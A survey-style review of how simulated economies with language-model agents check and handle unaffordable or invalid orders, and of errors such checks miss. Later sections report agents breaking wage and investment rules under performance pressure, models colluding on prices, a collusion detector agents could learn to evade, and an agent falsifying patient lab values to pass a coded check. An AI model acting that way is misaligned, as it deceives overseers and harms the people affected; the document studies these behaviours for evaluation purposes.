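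None of these studies tests a generated or learned check in an economy with many simultaneous agents and changing prices. The AutoHarness games have at most two players. Poker and High Society, an auction card game, are the closest to an economy, but Lou and colleagues included neither in the 32 games that a language model played with the verifier. Han and colleagues used single-agent puzzles.

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) studies seller agents that negotiate in a simulated marketplace. A tool called ToolGuard generated seven checks from written policies, and these checks rejected 120 first proposals and 46 revised ones. The counts do not show how many rejections were correct. The checks applied to one seller's proposal at a time, so they did not test whether one balance could cover several orders.

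### When the engine's rules are available

Researchers who build a simulated economy usually control its engine, which already has to check whether actions are feasible. With access to the engine, they can call its check directly or try the action on a copy of the state. A learned version of the check can at best match it. AutoHarness learned from the output of the game engines' checks, and Lou and colleagues report better results when the game text includes the legal moves, because the code can copy them.

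Learning is more useful when the agent's designer cannot see the rules, as in a commercial game. A language model can also save a programmer work by turning a complete written specification into code, and the models in Aguilar Martín's study did this well. But it may add unnecessary checks. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines self-improving harnesses that guard against failures that never happened. In one version of its experiment, the model must cite, for each guard it proposes, a game in which that guard would have prevented a failure. A judge rejects any guard whose citation it cannot confirm.

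The programmer can then test the generated code more thoroughly than sampled play allows. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a generated program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. An economy of ten agents with balances from 0 to 100 tokens has more than 10^20 combinations of balances, too many to test. But a budget check depends only on the cost and one balance, so the programmer can test all 10,201 pairs if costs also run from 0 to 100.

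For larger rules, a model can write a proof that a computer checks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for verifying software. A proof checker checked each attempt and returned the failing step, and the agent could try up to thirty times. A similar proof that no accepted order can make a balance negative would hold in every state, including those that tests never reach, but it would not cover a rule that the programmer forgot to state.

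## What the simulation does with a rejected action

When a validator rejects an infeasible action, the simulation engine can drop it, change it into a feasible one, or ask the model for another. Each option leaves the agent with a different inventory and balance, so the choice can change a study's results even if the models behave identically.

### One unaffordable order under five rules

Suppose an agent with 100 tokens bids for 3 units of wood at 20 tokens each and 4 more units at 15. Each bid costs 60, so the agent can afford either one but not both. The table shows what happens to the two bids under five rejection rules if the agent pays what it bids.

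| Rule | Bids that remain | Units bought | Tokens spent | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cancel the lowest-priced bid | 3 at 20 | 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Trim the lowest-priced bid | 3 at 20, 2 at 15 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| Scale both bids down | 2 at 20, 3 at 15 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| Ask the model again | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose an agent with 100 tokens bids for 3 units at 20 tokens each and 4 units at 15, for a total of 120. If the simulation trims the order, it keeps the first bid and spends the remaining 40 tokens on 2 units at 15. If it scales the order, it multiplies both quantities by 100/120, which gives 2.5 and 3.33 units, and rounds them down to 2 and 3. If it lets the model try again, the model might drop either bid, reduce both, or send the same order.

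An engine that checks the bids one at a time gives a sixth result, which depends on the order in which the model listed them. The agent gets 3 units at 20 if the bid at 20 comes first, or 4 units at 15 if the bid at 15 does.

The rule also affects other agents. Suppose the wood is sold in an auction that fills the highest bids first and sets a single price for all trades, the one at which the most units trade. Sellers offer 4 units at 12 tokens and 2 more at 15, and a second buyer bids for 2 units at 12.

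| Rule | Market price | First agent buys | Second buyer gets | First agent's wealth if wood later sells at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 | 6 | 0 | 130 |
| Reject everything | 12 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Cancel the lowest-priced bid | 12 | 3 | 1 | 124 |
| Trim the lowest-priced bid | 15 | 5 | 0 | 125 |
| Scale both bids down | 15 | 5 | 0 | 125 |

If the engine cancels the lowest-priced bid, 4 units can trade at 12 but only 3 at 15, so the price is 12. If it trims the bid instead, 5 units can trade at 15. The second buyer made no mistake, but whether it gets two units, one or none depends on how the engine treats someone else's order.

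Without any check, the first agent would have bought 6 units for 90 tokens, which it could afford. Buyers in a single-price auction often pay less than they bid, so a check on the full value of the bids is safe but stricter than necessary.

### Rules in published simulations

The stock market in *Dissecting AI Trading* uses the second rule in the tables. Its 20 or 24 agents each start with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and trade for 20 periods. Cash earns 5% per period, a share pays an average dividend of 0.7, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. A share is therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and a price well above that is a bubble. When an agent's bids exceed its cash, the engine cancels the lowest-priced bids until the agent's cash covers the rest. An agent that returns invalid JSON loses its turn and gets an error message.

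When an agent offers more shares than it holds, the engine keeps the offers with the highest asking prices and cancels the excess. If an agent with 4 shares offers 4 at 13 and another 4 at 18, only the offers at 18 remain. This leaves fewer cheap shares on the market and tends to push the price up. The effect of the rule for buyers is harder to predict, because keeping the highest bids preserves demand at high prices, but the same money then buys fewer shares.

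These details matter in a study of bubbles, especially one that compares models. The average squared gap between the price and 14 ranged from 0.0012 in a market of DeepSeek V3 agents to 113.83 in a market of Llama 3.1 70B agents. If one model overbids more often than another, the engine rewrites more of its orders, and the rule may cause part of the difference between their markets. The study also finds that the gap between bids and offers predicts the next price change. That gap depends on whether orders are counted before or after cancellation, since the agent in the example bids for 7 units before and 3 after.

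*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Twenty language models, each running a shop with 22,500 in starting funds, compete to buy eight products from one supplier and resell them. In each of a run's six steps, the models submit sealed bids, the highest bids win the stock, and winners pay what they bid. Each model then sets retail prices and writes a slogan. Simulated customers are more likely to notice a shop whose slogan matches their tastes, and they buy from the cheapest shop they have noticed.

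Bids that together exceed a shop's funds are invalid and win nothing. Each step has two bidding rounds, and only the final bids count. The prompt states whether the model overspent on its most recent bid, so a model that overspends in the first round can correct itself in the second.

Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the highest average profit, 36,589. Qwen3 30B-A3B never made a valid bid and earned 0. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a formatting error, so this is a case of malformed output, not overspending. Qwen still finished 19th of 20, ahead of ERNIE 4.5 21B, which traded and lost an average of 58. Qwen also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.796 against 0.603) on a measure of how stable a shop's orders and sales are, but Zheng and colleagues warn that inactive shops can look stable on this measure.

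In this market, a rejected bid can leave a shop without stock to sell, and so with less money for the next auction. The share of customer demand that a shop could meet correlated strongly with its profit (0.88). The other 19 shops benefit when one shop's bids are invalid, since they compete for the same stock.

Other financial simulations trim or skip orders. In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), the engine reduces each order to what the agent's cash or shares allow, in whole lots of 100 shares. An agent with 10,000 in cash that orders 1,000 shares at 12 could pay for 833 but gets 800. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulator of market crashes, logs rejected orders and otherwise ignores them. The trading benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) also logs rejected orders and still processes the rest of the turn.

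In the trading simulation of Luo and colleagues, a rejected order leaves the ledger unchanged and simulated time still advances. Each prompt describes the current portfolio but contains no earlier messages, so the model has no record of the failed order and may send it again.

### A town where agents kept repeating a failed action

The simulated town of Regmi and colleagues shows that giving the agent a readable error message may not be enough. The town copies a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 places. Its 100 agents choose from 19 actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or inviting someone to talk. The study covers 91 runs and 2.44 million decisions.

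The total amount of money in the simulation matched the sum of all balances at each of the 41,328 hourly records. A second program, written in a different programming language, confirmed that every agent's change in wealth equalled the sum of its recorded transactions. The failed purchases described below therefore did not create or destroy money.

In the main runs, which lasted two simulated weeks, agents attempted about 1,300 purchases per run, and about 13% failed. The failure rate hardly changed when the number of tourists rose twelvefold. The published rate does not separate lack of money from other causes, such as an unavailable product. Lack of money is unlikely to be the main cause for the typical agent, which had about 24,000 rupees, because agents in one set of runs spent an average of about 1,900 rupees on purchases in 13 days. But wealth was very unequal, and agents kept part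 of their money in the bank, so some may have had too little cash.

When gpt-oss-20b replaced Qwen3.8-27B and everything else stayed the same, including the rules and random seeds, the failure rate of economic actions rose by 110% and median wealth fell by 23%. One model's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, even in the same economy.

Part of that difference could come from the software around the model. At first, 24% of the answers from gpt-oss-20b were malformed. Doubling the maximum answer length reduced this to 6%, and further repairs reduced it to 0.86%. The engine discarded malformed answers without a retry, so the agents lost about 460 turns per run, while Qwen lost almost none.

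The error that agents ignored most often came from the platform's limit on how many conversations an agent can join. Beyond the limit, an invitation fails with the message "you are already in too many conversations", which happened 3,894 times in one run. It was the most common error from the social tool described earlier, which the agents kept using although it almost always failed.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears. The message described the problem, but the obvious remedy was to free a place by leaving a conversation, and that action failed 97.7% of the time. The agents could still have stopped sending invitations, but they mostly did not.

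### Controlled tests of error messages

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested what an error message should contain. Two models played 50 short text games, writing a plan of up to four commands for each. If a command was not allowed, the model received feedback and could try again, with at most four attempts in total. The table shows how many games each model won.

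| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the invalid command | 14 | 8 |
| Its position and text, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Position, text and a list of allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The list of allowed commands accounted for most of the gain, and the format made almost no difference. More attempts did not make up for the missing information. With the basic message, Qwen won 4 games in a subset of 15, whether it had four attempts or eight.

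A budget error can include similar information. For the example order, the engine could reply that the bids cost 120, that the agent has 100, and that the agent can afford either 3 units at 20 and up to 2 at 15, or 4 at 15 and up to 2 at 20. Such a reply works like an action mask, but the agent sees it only after a mistake. It also steers the agent towards the options it lists. Ray and Goyal showed at most 12 commands in a fixed order and did not test whether a different order would change the model's choice.

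An agent may repeat a failed action more because the action is in its transcript than because of what the error message says. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible tool calls, the models assigned an average probability of 0.06 to a call that would fail. Once the transcript contained that call and its error message, the probability rose to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy the call from the transcript. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect.

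Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks on its own.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| It also sees an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| It sees a short description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 33% |
| It sees nothing, because the program deletes the attempt | 80% | 33% |
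| It sees the call and the error, and the decoder blocks repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the rejected attempt led to the most repeated calls because the model always chose its most probable answer, so the same prompt produced the same call. With that setting, a simulation that resends the prompt without mentioning the rejection will usually get the same unaffordable order back. Random sampling would make a different answer more likely. But fewer repeats did not mean more solved tasks, and 24 tasks are too few to explain why the instruction helped.

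The position of the error message also affects whether a model recovers. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they replaced the failed call with a note about it, Llama models often gave up instead of trying again. Keeping the call and adding the note as a new user message avoided this. On a benchmark of tool failures, this format raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on a second set of 24 tasks, and no single format was best for every model.

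These experiments did not involve budgets and used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. The results support including the agent's balance and some affordable alternatives in the error message, but how much this would help in a simulated economy is unknown.

Retries are also risky if the engine's reply gets lost. Woo and colleagues note that a timeout does not prove an operation failed. An agent that resends its order may buy the goods twice, unless the engine gives each order an identifier and ignores duplicates.

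### How each rule can bias the results

Retries favour models that recover well from mistakes. Suppose two models each make an unaffordable bid in 10% of their decisions. One corrects itself on 90% of retries and the other on 20%. After up to three retries, the first still fails in 0.01% of decisions and the second in about 5%. A study that reports only the final rate would make the first model look far better at budgeting, although both made the same number of initial mistakes. Retries also give agents that make mistakes more information and more time to reason than agents whose first bid is valid.

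**Trimming hides mistakes and can make a cautious agent look reckless.** For example, an agent with 100 tokens might believe it has 1,000 and order 20 units at 10 tokens each, intending to spend a fifth of its wealth. If the engine trims the order to 10 units, the agent spends everything it has, and a researcher who sees only completed trades would conclude that it likes risk. If the engine rejected the order, the same agent would look like a saver.

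When a simulation silently skips a rejected purchase, the ledger looks the same as if the agent had chosen to save, because no money moves in either case. In one of their main findings, Regmi and colleagues estimated from purchases that 20 randomly chosen agents given 5,000 rupees each spent only 4% of the gift, compared with 20–50% for human households. Failed purchases could have lowered this estimate, but they cannot explain so large a gap. If the 13% of purchases that failed had all succeeded at the average price, spending would have been about 15% higher, raising the estimate from 4% to 4.6%. With a higher failure rate or a smaller gap, the same correction could change the conclusion.

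**Ending a session early can exclude it from the rejection rate.** In the trading simulation of Luo and colleagues, an invalid answer or a connection that keeps failing ends the session, and the main rejection rates come only from completed sessions. Kimi K3 completed 77.3% of its sessions, compared with 96.7% for Claude Fable. Kimi K3's rejection rate was 18.9%, but including the missing sessions could change it substantially. The rate over all sessions would be about 15% if every order in the missing sessions had been valid, and about 37% if every one had been rejected. The same calculation for Claude Fable gives a range of 11% to 14%.

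**When the simulation replaces a rejected action with a fallback, the results mix the engine's behaviour with the model's.** In the game study *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), the program replaces an invalid action with a safe legal one where possible and records the failure. If the safe action in an economy were always to wait, agents that often chose invalid actions would look patient. A random fallback would add purchases that no agent chose.

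Penalties and corrections also change behaviour. Cattle Trade reveals an overbidder's wealth to its opponents, which affects how they bid. AucArena prevents later mistakes by correcting a bidder's false beliefs.

### When the choice of rule matters little

If failures are rare, the rule for handling them may hardly affect the results. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. In one version, the program asked again after an unreadable answer and picked a letter at random if that failed. In another, it picked at random straight away. Under both rules, the agents settled on M in 35% of runs and on Q in the rest. Fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, so the program seldom used either rule. With only 20 runs per version, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

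A simple bound shows why rare failures have a small direct effect. If the engine rejects a share f of decisions, and two rejection rules never differ by more than D tokens in what an agent spends on one decision, then the direct effect on average spending is at most

f · D

At f = 1% and D = 100 tokens, the bound is 1 token per decision. With the same D, it would be 13 tokens at the simulated town's 13% failure rate for purchases. The bound leaves out later effects, such as a price change that alters other agents' orders or a shop that misses one auction and can't afford the next. It also applies to an average over all agents, so a single model can still fail completely, as Qwen3 30B-A3B did.

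### What a study should report

Few studies give readers enough information to judge these effects. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and asked whether an independent programmer could rebuild each one. Of the 27 papers where the question applied, 23 left the retry policy undetermined, and 25 of 27 gave no failure rate. One person did the scoring, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the reporting gap is large. Their proposed standard extends ODD, a common template for describing agent-based simulations. Authors would state how the program reads an answer, what makes an answer invalid, how often the program retries, what happens after the last failure, what other agents see, and how often failures occur.

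An economic simulation needs a few more details:

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Malformed answers, unaffordable orders and other rule violations, counted separately | Whether agents overspent or failed for another reason |
| Failure rates before and after retries | Whether a model avoids mistakes or only corrects them |
| Quantities ordered and quantities carried out | How much demand the engine removed |
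| Decisions to wait, separate from rejected orders | Whether low spending was a choice |
| Unfinished sessions and sessions without orders | Whether the remaining sample is representative |
| The exact error message and what the agent remembers of it | Whether the agent could have learned from the failure |
| Which orders the engine cancels first, and how it rounds | How to reproduce the trades |

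Some studies already publish part of this. *From Knowing to Doing* reports separately how often models abstain and how often their answers cannot be read. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), a simulation of people using a recommender system, reports that a backup model made about 0.6% of decisions and that about 0.04% were made at random, which shows that random choices had little direct influence.

The log has to keep the order the agent submitted as well as the trade that followed, because discarded answers can otherwise be lost. In the simulated town, the log of individual calls omitted the malformed answers from gpt-oss-20b, and an audit found the omission only because the number of tokens did not match a second count.

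If the simulation saved the original orders, a researcher can test how the rejection rule affects a single round without calling any model again. A program can apply each rule to the same orders and compare the resulting prices and trades, as in the wood auction above. Testing the effect on later rounds requires new runs, because the agents would have seen different prices and balances. If the main result holds under both the strictest rule and trimming, the choice between them probably did not cause it.

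## Errors that feasibility checks do not catch

Even when every order that reaches the ledger is affordable, agents can pay too much, spend a budget on the wrong things, or break a rule the engine does not enforce. None of these errors appears in the log as a rejected order.

### Valid trades at poor prices

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence into an economy for language-model agents. Each turn, the agents first bargain in plain language and agree on binding trades. They then run converters, which turn some resources into others, such as 3 Energy into 1 Hypertech. Finally, they submit sealed bids for colonies and technologies that can raise later production. They bid with Ships, which they can also trade for other resources. An agent's score is the total value of its holdings at the end of the game.

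The engine checks that both sides of a trade own what they promise, that a converter has its inputs, and that an agent does not bid more Ships than it has. The agents usually passed these checks, but they sometimes priced a Ship much higher than its value in the game, which is about 1.

| Agent | Trade or offer | Listed value given | Listed value received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Bought 1 Ship for 3 Industry | 3 | 1 |
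| Claude Opus 4 | Offered 2 Food for 1 Ship | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sold 1 Ship for 2 Culture | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen-Plus | Asked 4 Culture and 1 Biotech for 1 Ship | 1 | 5.5 |

Feng, Chen and He present all four as valuation errors, but by the listed values only the two buyers would lose. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained one unit at the expense of its partner, Claude Opus 4. Qwen-Plus asked for a price very much in its own favor, and its mistake was to call that price fair. The four cases illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

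A Ship can also be worth more than its listed value, because it can win a colony. The study estimates the worth of an agent's position as

U ≈ w·r + Σ γ^(k−t) · yield, summed over the turns k from t to H − 1

where r is what the agent holds, w the listed values, t the current turn, H the end of the game and γ a discount on later production. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had spent its new Ship on a colony that produced one unit in each of four remaining turns. Without discounting, it would have paid 3 and received 4. If the Ship won nothing, the agent would have paid 3 for something worth 1.

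A validator could compute the listed values and reject any trade in which an agent gives up more than it gets. That would have stopped GPT-4o-mini's purchase, but it would also block the profitable version. The check would need to forecast the auction and later production to distinguish the two. Showing the agent a warning with both totals before it confirms would be safer. Feng, Chen and He suggest checking valuations explicitly but leave it to future work.

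Some poor trades look fair by the listed values. In another recorded game, an agent held a scarce unit of Hypertech that several others wanted, and it accepted the first reasonable offer. To catch this mistake, a check would need information about what the other buyers would have offered.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping to a limit and getting a good price are separate skills. In the study, 13 models each bargained 1,800 times with a programmed opponent. The buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. If these are 100 and 60, every price from 60 to 100 is within both limits, but a deal at 90 gives the buyer only a quarter of the surplus of 40.

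The models broke a hard rule, such as their own price limit, in at most 2.06% of negotiations, but where a deal was possible, their average share of the surplus ranged from 0.19 to 0.69. GPT-4o-mini broke no rules and had the lowest share, partly because it reached a deal only about half the time. A simple program that conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 0.27 of the surplus. GLM-5.1 had the highest share but broke a hard rule in 1.33% of its negotiations. A check on the buyer's price would require the seller's minimum, and its rulings would reveal that minimum, which the seller is trying to hide.

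A public list price makes checking easier. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models buy and sell real products. The prompt stated the buyer's budget, but no code enforced it. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of deals above budget (0.36%) and Qwen2.5-7B the highest (11.76%). But when the budget was 20% above the retail price, GPT-4o-mini and some other models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations the researchers examined, buyers often revealed their budgets, and sellers then raised their prices towards those budgets.

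A budget check would stop the first error but not the second. A cap at the retail price would stop both if the budget is at least that high, and it needs only the retail price, which is already in the prompt. In a shortage, though, the cap would stop an agent from paying a market price above retail.

### Staying within a budget without using it well

*EcoAgent-Bench*, by Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), consists of 304 tasks in which an agent has a budget and pays for the information it uses. A keyword search of local documents costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep research tool 260. In other tasks, the agent chooses between a cheap model and one that costs eight times as much.

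One question asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The local documents are not enough to answer it, but a full search costs 322 units, which is within the budget of 480. GPT-5.4 spent 228 units on cheaper searches and then gave up. Another question, with a budget of 90 units, asks who introduced a 14th-century system of musical notation. A local document contains the answer, but a program that always bought deep research spent 364 units to find it.

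To succeed, an agent has to answer correctly, consult the evidence and stay within the budget. In ten tasks no answer exists, and the agent must say so after looking. Wu and colleagues put 222 tasks in an upgrade group and 82 in a save group, and define

score = min(success rate in the upgrade group, success rate in the save group)

An average over all tasks would favour agents that always spend heavily, because the upgrade group is larger. Taking the lower rate exposes them.

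| Agent | Upgrade group | Save group | Score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always buys research | 100% | 12% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Program that starts with cheap tools | 24% | 34% | 23.9% | 71 |
| Program that watches its budget | 50% | 22% | 22.0% | 173 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 7.3% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.6% | 97 |

The programs are not fair competitors for the models, because they can read the correct answer once they reach the step that would reveal it. They show instead what a fixed way of spending can achieve. The third program never exceeded a budget and still scored only 22.0%, so its failures must come from which tools it bought and when it stopped. (Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.6% in a different set-up, which did not record what the agent paid for each action.)

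An agent that buys nothing stays within every budget but solves almost nothing. GPT-5.4 came closest to this. It had the lowest average cost of the three models in the table, but it solved so few tasks that each success cost about 2,500 units, compared with about 860 for Claude Sonnet. On the 115 tasks that required deep research, GPT-5.4 bought it once with a budget of 370 and three times with 644. A budget of 202 was too small to buy it. Gemini made the opposite mistake of buying deep research when it wasn't needed. On 72 tasks that could be answered with cheap evidence, it bought deep research 1.4% of the time with a budget of 90 and 19.4% of the time with 480.

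The score also does not penalize some waste. The upgrade group includes 53 tasks that the cheaper model could solve, but the program that always buys the expensive option still succeeded on the whole group because its budget covered the extra expense.

To catch wasteful research, a coded check needs information on whether the cheap documents already contain the answer. Wu and colleagues established this in advance for each task, but an engine usually can't determine it before the agent has paid. Using only a log of past actions, the engine could require a local search before it sells deep research. That would delay an agent with good reason to skip the search, and it would not stop one that searches, finds the answer and buys the research anyway.

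Underspending is even harder to catch, because a validator cannot reject an order that the agent never submits. In the vending-machine simulation of Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left most of its shelf space empty, which broke no rule. An engine could send a reminder when an agent has both cash and empty shelves, but it would also remind agents that were sensibly saving for next week's delivery.

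### Rules that the engine does not enforce

Agents in an economy may also have to obey laws and company policies. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested whether agents do so with the EconSafeBench benchmark. Its 828 cases cover portfolio management, market making (quoting prices at which others can trade), financial advice and credit, hiring, and online platforms. The violations include broken limits, deception, discrimination and misuse of private data.

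The pressure to break a rule comes from a performance target alone, from a user who asks for the violation, or from another actor, such as a manager or client, who pushes for it. The violation rate is the share of the agent's actions that broke the rule, not counting cases in which it took no action.

GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate, 8.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 10.7%. Five other models had rates between 24.2% and 28.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 40.6%. The seven larger models' average rates were highest on platforms (46.2%) and in hiring (35.3%), where pursuing higher revenue or lower labour costs led the agent directly towards a legal limit.

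The source of the pressure had opposite effects on two of the rules, the cap on the share of a fund that can go into a single risky asset and the minimum wage. The table gives violation rates in per cent.

| Model | Asset cap: target only | Asset cap: user asks | Asset cap: other actor | Wage: target only | Wage: user asks | Wage: other actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
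| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 38 | 3 | 100 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 82 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 98 | 25 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 81 | 25 | 100 | 77 |

No model exceeded the asset cap when a user asked it to, but several did when they had only a target for returns. A test made up only of requests to break rules would therefore have missed these violations. For the minimum wage, user requests produced by far the most violations. When users requested an illegal wage, GLM-5 agreed in 17% of cases. Its 57% rate is higher because it excludes the 71% of cases in which the model took no action.

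Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and made the target harder to meet every ten. In the last ten periods of the hiring task, the target wage was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then set illegal wages in 46.7% to 100% of their decisions, while GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. In the portfolio task, GPT-5.4 went from no violations in the first ten periods to 100% in the next ten, when no permitted trade could meet the target. In matched runs with a constant target, no model broke either rule. Because the violations rose as soon as the target became impossible to meet within the rules, the experiment is better evidence about impossible targets than about long exposure to pressure.

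An engine could enforce some of these rules as easily as a budget, while others require a judgement.

| Rule | What a check would need | Legitimate action it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | The wage and the legal minimum | None, if the minimum is the right one for that worker |
| Cap on one asset | Holdings, prices and the cap | A sale that cuts an excessive holding but leaves it above the cap |
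| Emergency price ceiling | The price, the ceiling and whether an emergency is in force | A high price outside the affected area |
| Equal pay | Both candidates' profiles and offers | Higher pay for experience that the profile omits |
| Limits on client data | The fields allowed for the task | None, if the engine hides only the other fields |
| Disclosure of fees | The full fee schedule and the wording of the offer | An offer that discloses the fee in unusual words |

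Ling and colleagues used code to check compliance with most of the rules, but used a language model to judge omissions, misleading understatement and customer profiling. On a sample of 92 decisions, this judge agreed with human reviewers 89.1% of the time. Agreement on understatement was only 77.1%, mostly because the judge missed violations. An engine that used such a judge to block actions would let some deception through.

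A check on a number can also pass an action that differs from the agent's plan. In one published case, Qwen2.5-7B revised a draft hiring plan, raising pay during probation from 2,180 to 2,320 yuan for all candidates and setting their pay after probation at 2,570. But its tool calls gave 2,320 to one candidate and 2,570 to another. Both wages were legal, so the program scored the case as compliant.

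EconSafeBench does not test any added safeguards, but *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests some in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Any output within a firm's capacity is feasible, but over many rounds the firms can divide the market so that each dominates one product. The study ran the simulation 90 times under each of three conditions.

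| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Program that detects collusion and imposes penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. The program needed a record of each firm's output, from which it calculated, among other things, how concentrated each market was:

concentration = Σ s_i²

where s_i is firm i's share of the output. In the earlier experiment that this study builds on, firms often settled near 80 and 5 units of a product, which gives a concentration of 0.89. An equal split gives 0.50. But competition does not always lead to an equal split. With that experiment's price formula, 100 − Q/2 for a total output of Q, and unit costs of 40 and 50, competing firms would make about 47 and 27 units, for a concentration of 0.54. A rule that required equal shares would punish the first firm for having lower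 costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore set their thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that the program would miss some early collusion.

The program based its fines on the same kinds of measures that the study used to score collusion, so firms could also have lowered their scores by learning to stay below the thresholds. The study acknowledges this risk. It used only small, fast models, but newer ones can collude too. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated prices by email when they ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A check of prices alone could not distinguish such a deal from three sellers raising their prices because their costs had gone up.

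### Miscounting and knowing violation

An agent that bids more than it has may have miscounted, or it may know its balance and bid anyway. A budget check stops both bids, but the underlying problems need different remedies. The balance snapshots and written-out sums described earlier can help an agent that miscounts, but not one that knowingly breaks a limit, because it already has the right figures.

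An experimenter can change one thing at a time to test whether an agent overspends because it miscounted or because it has a reason to. If the overspending stops when the prompt states the balance, the total cost and the limit, the agent had probably miscounted. If it continues, the experimenter can keep those figures in the prompt and remove the reason to overspend. The constant-target runs in EconSafeBench are this second kind of test. The same models obeyed the rules when their targets allowed it, so inability cannot explain the later violations. Either explanation could still account for the overbids in Cattle Trade.

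An agent that obeys a rule under one target and breaks it under another may not have had the rule in mind when it broke it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 office-style tasks in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule, and four language models judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. When the models were then asked to judge their own runs, the 11 that had committed violations each recognised between 60.9% and 95.7% of them as unethical.

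These models could recognise most of the violations when asked. But a model judging a finished run is being asked an ethical question, which it was not asked while it worked. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent strongly focused on its target can fail to recall the rule at all. Such an agent needs a reminder when it decides, whereas an agent that weighs the rule and rejects it needs a limit it can't cross or a target it can meet legally.

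One reported case shows how an agent can get around a coded check. MiniMax M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, and a script accepted only patients with a lab value of 10.0 or less. Thirty patients qualified, and another 25 had a value of 10.5. The agent called these values data entry errors, without evidence, and replaced them with figures between 5.1 and 7.5. The script's comparison was correct, but the agent could edit the records the script read. In a simulated economy, agents should therefore be able to change the ledger only through validated actions.

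In a study of whether agents obey rules, enforcing a rule in code changes the behaviour being studied. The log can still record the first illegal wage that an agent tries to set, but after that the agent has evidence that the engine enforces the rule.
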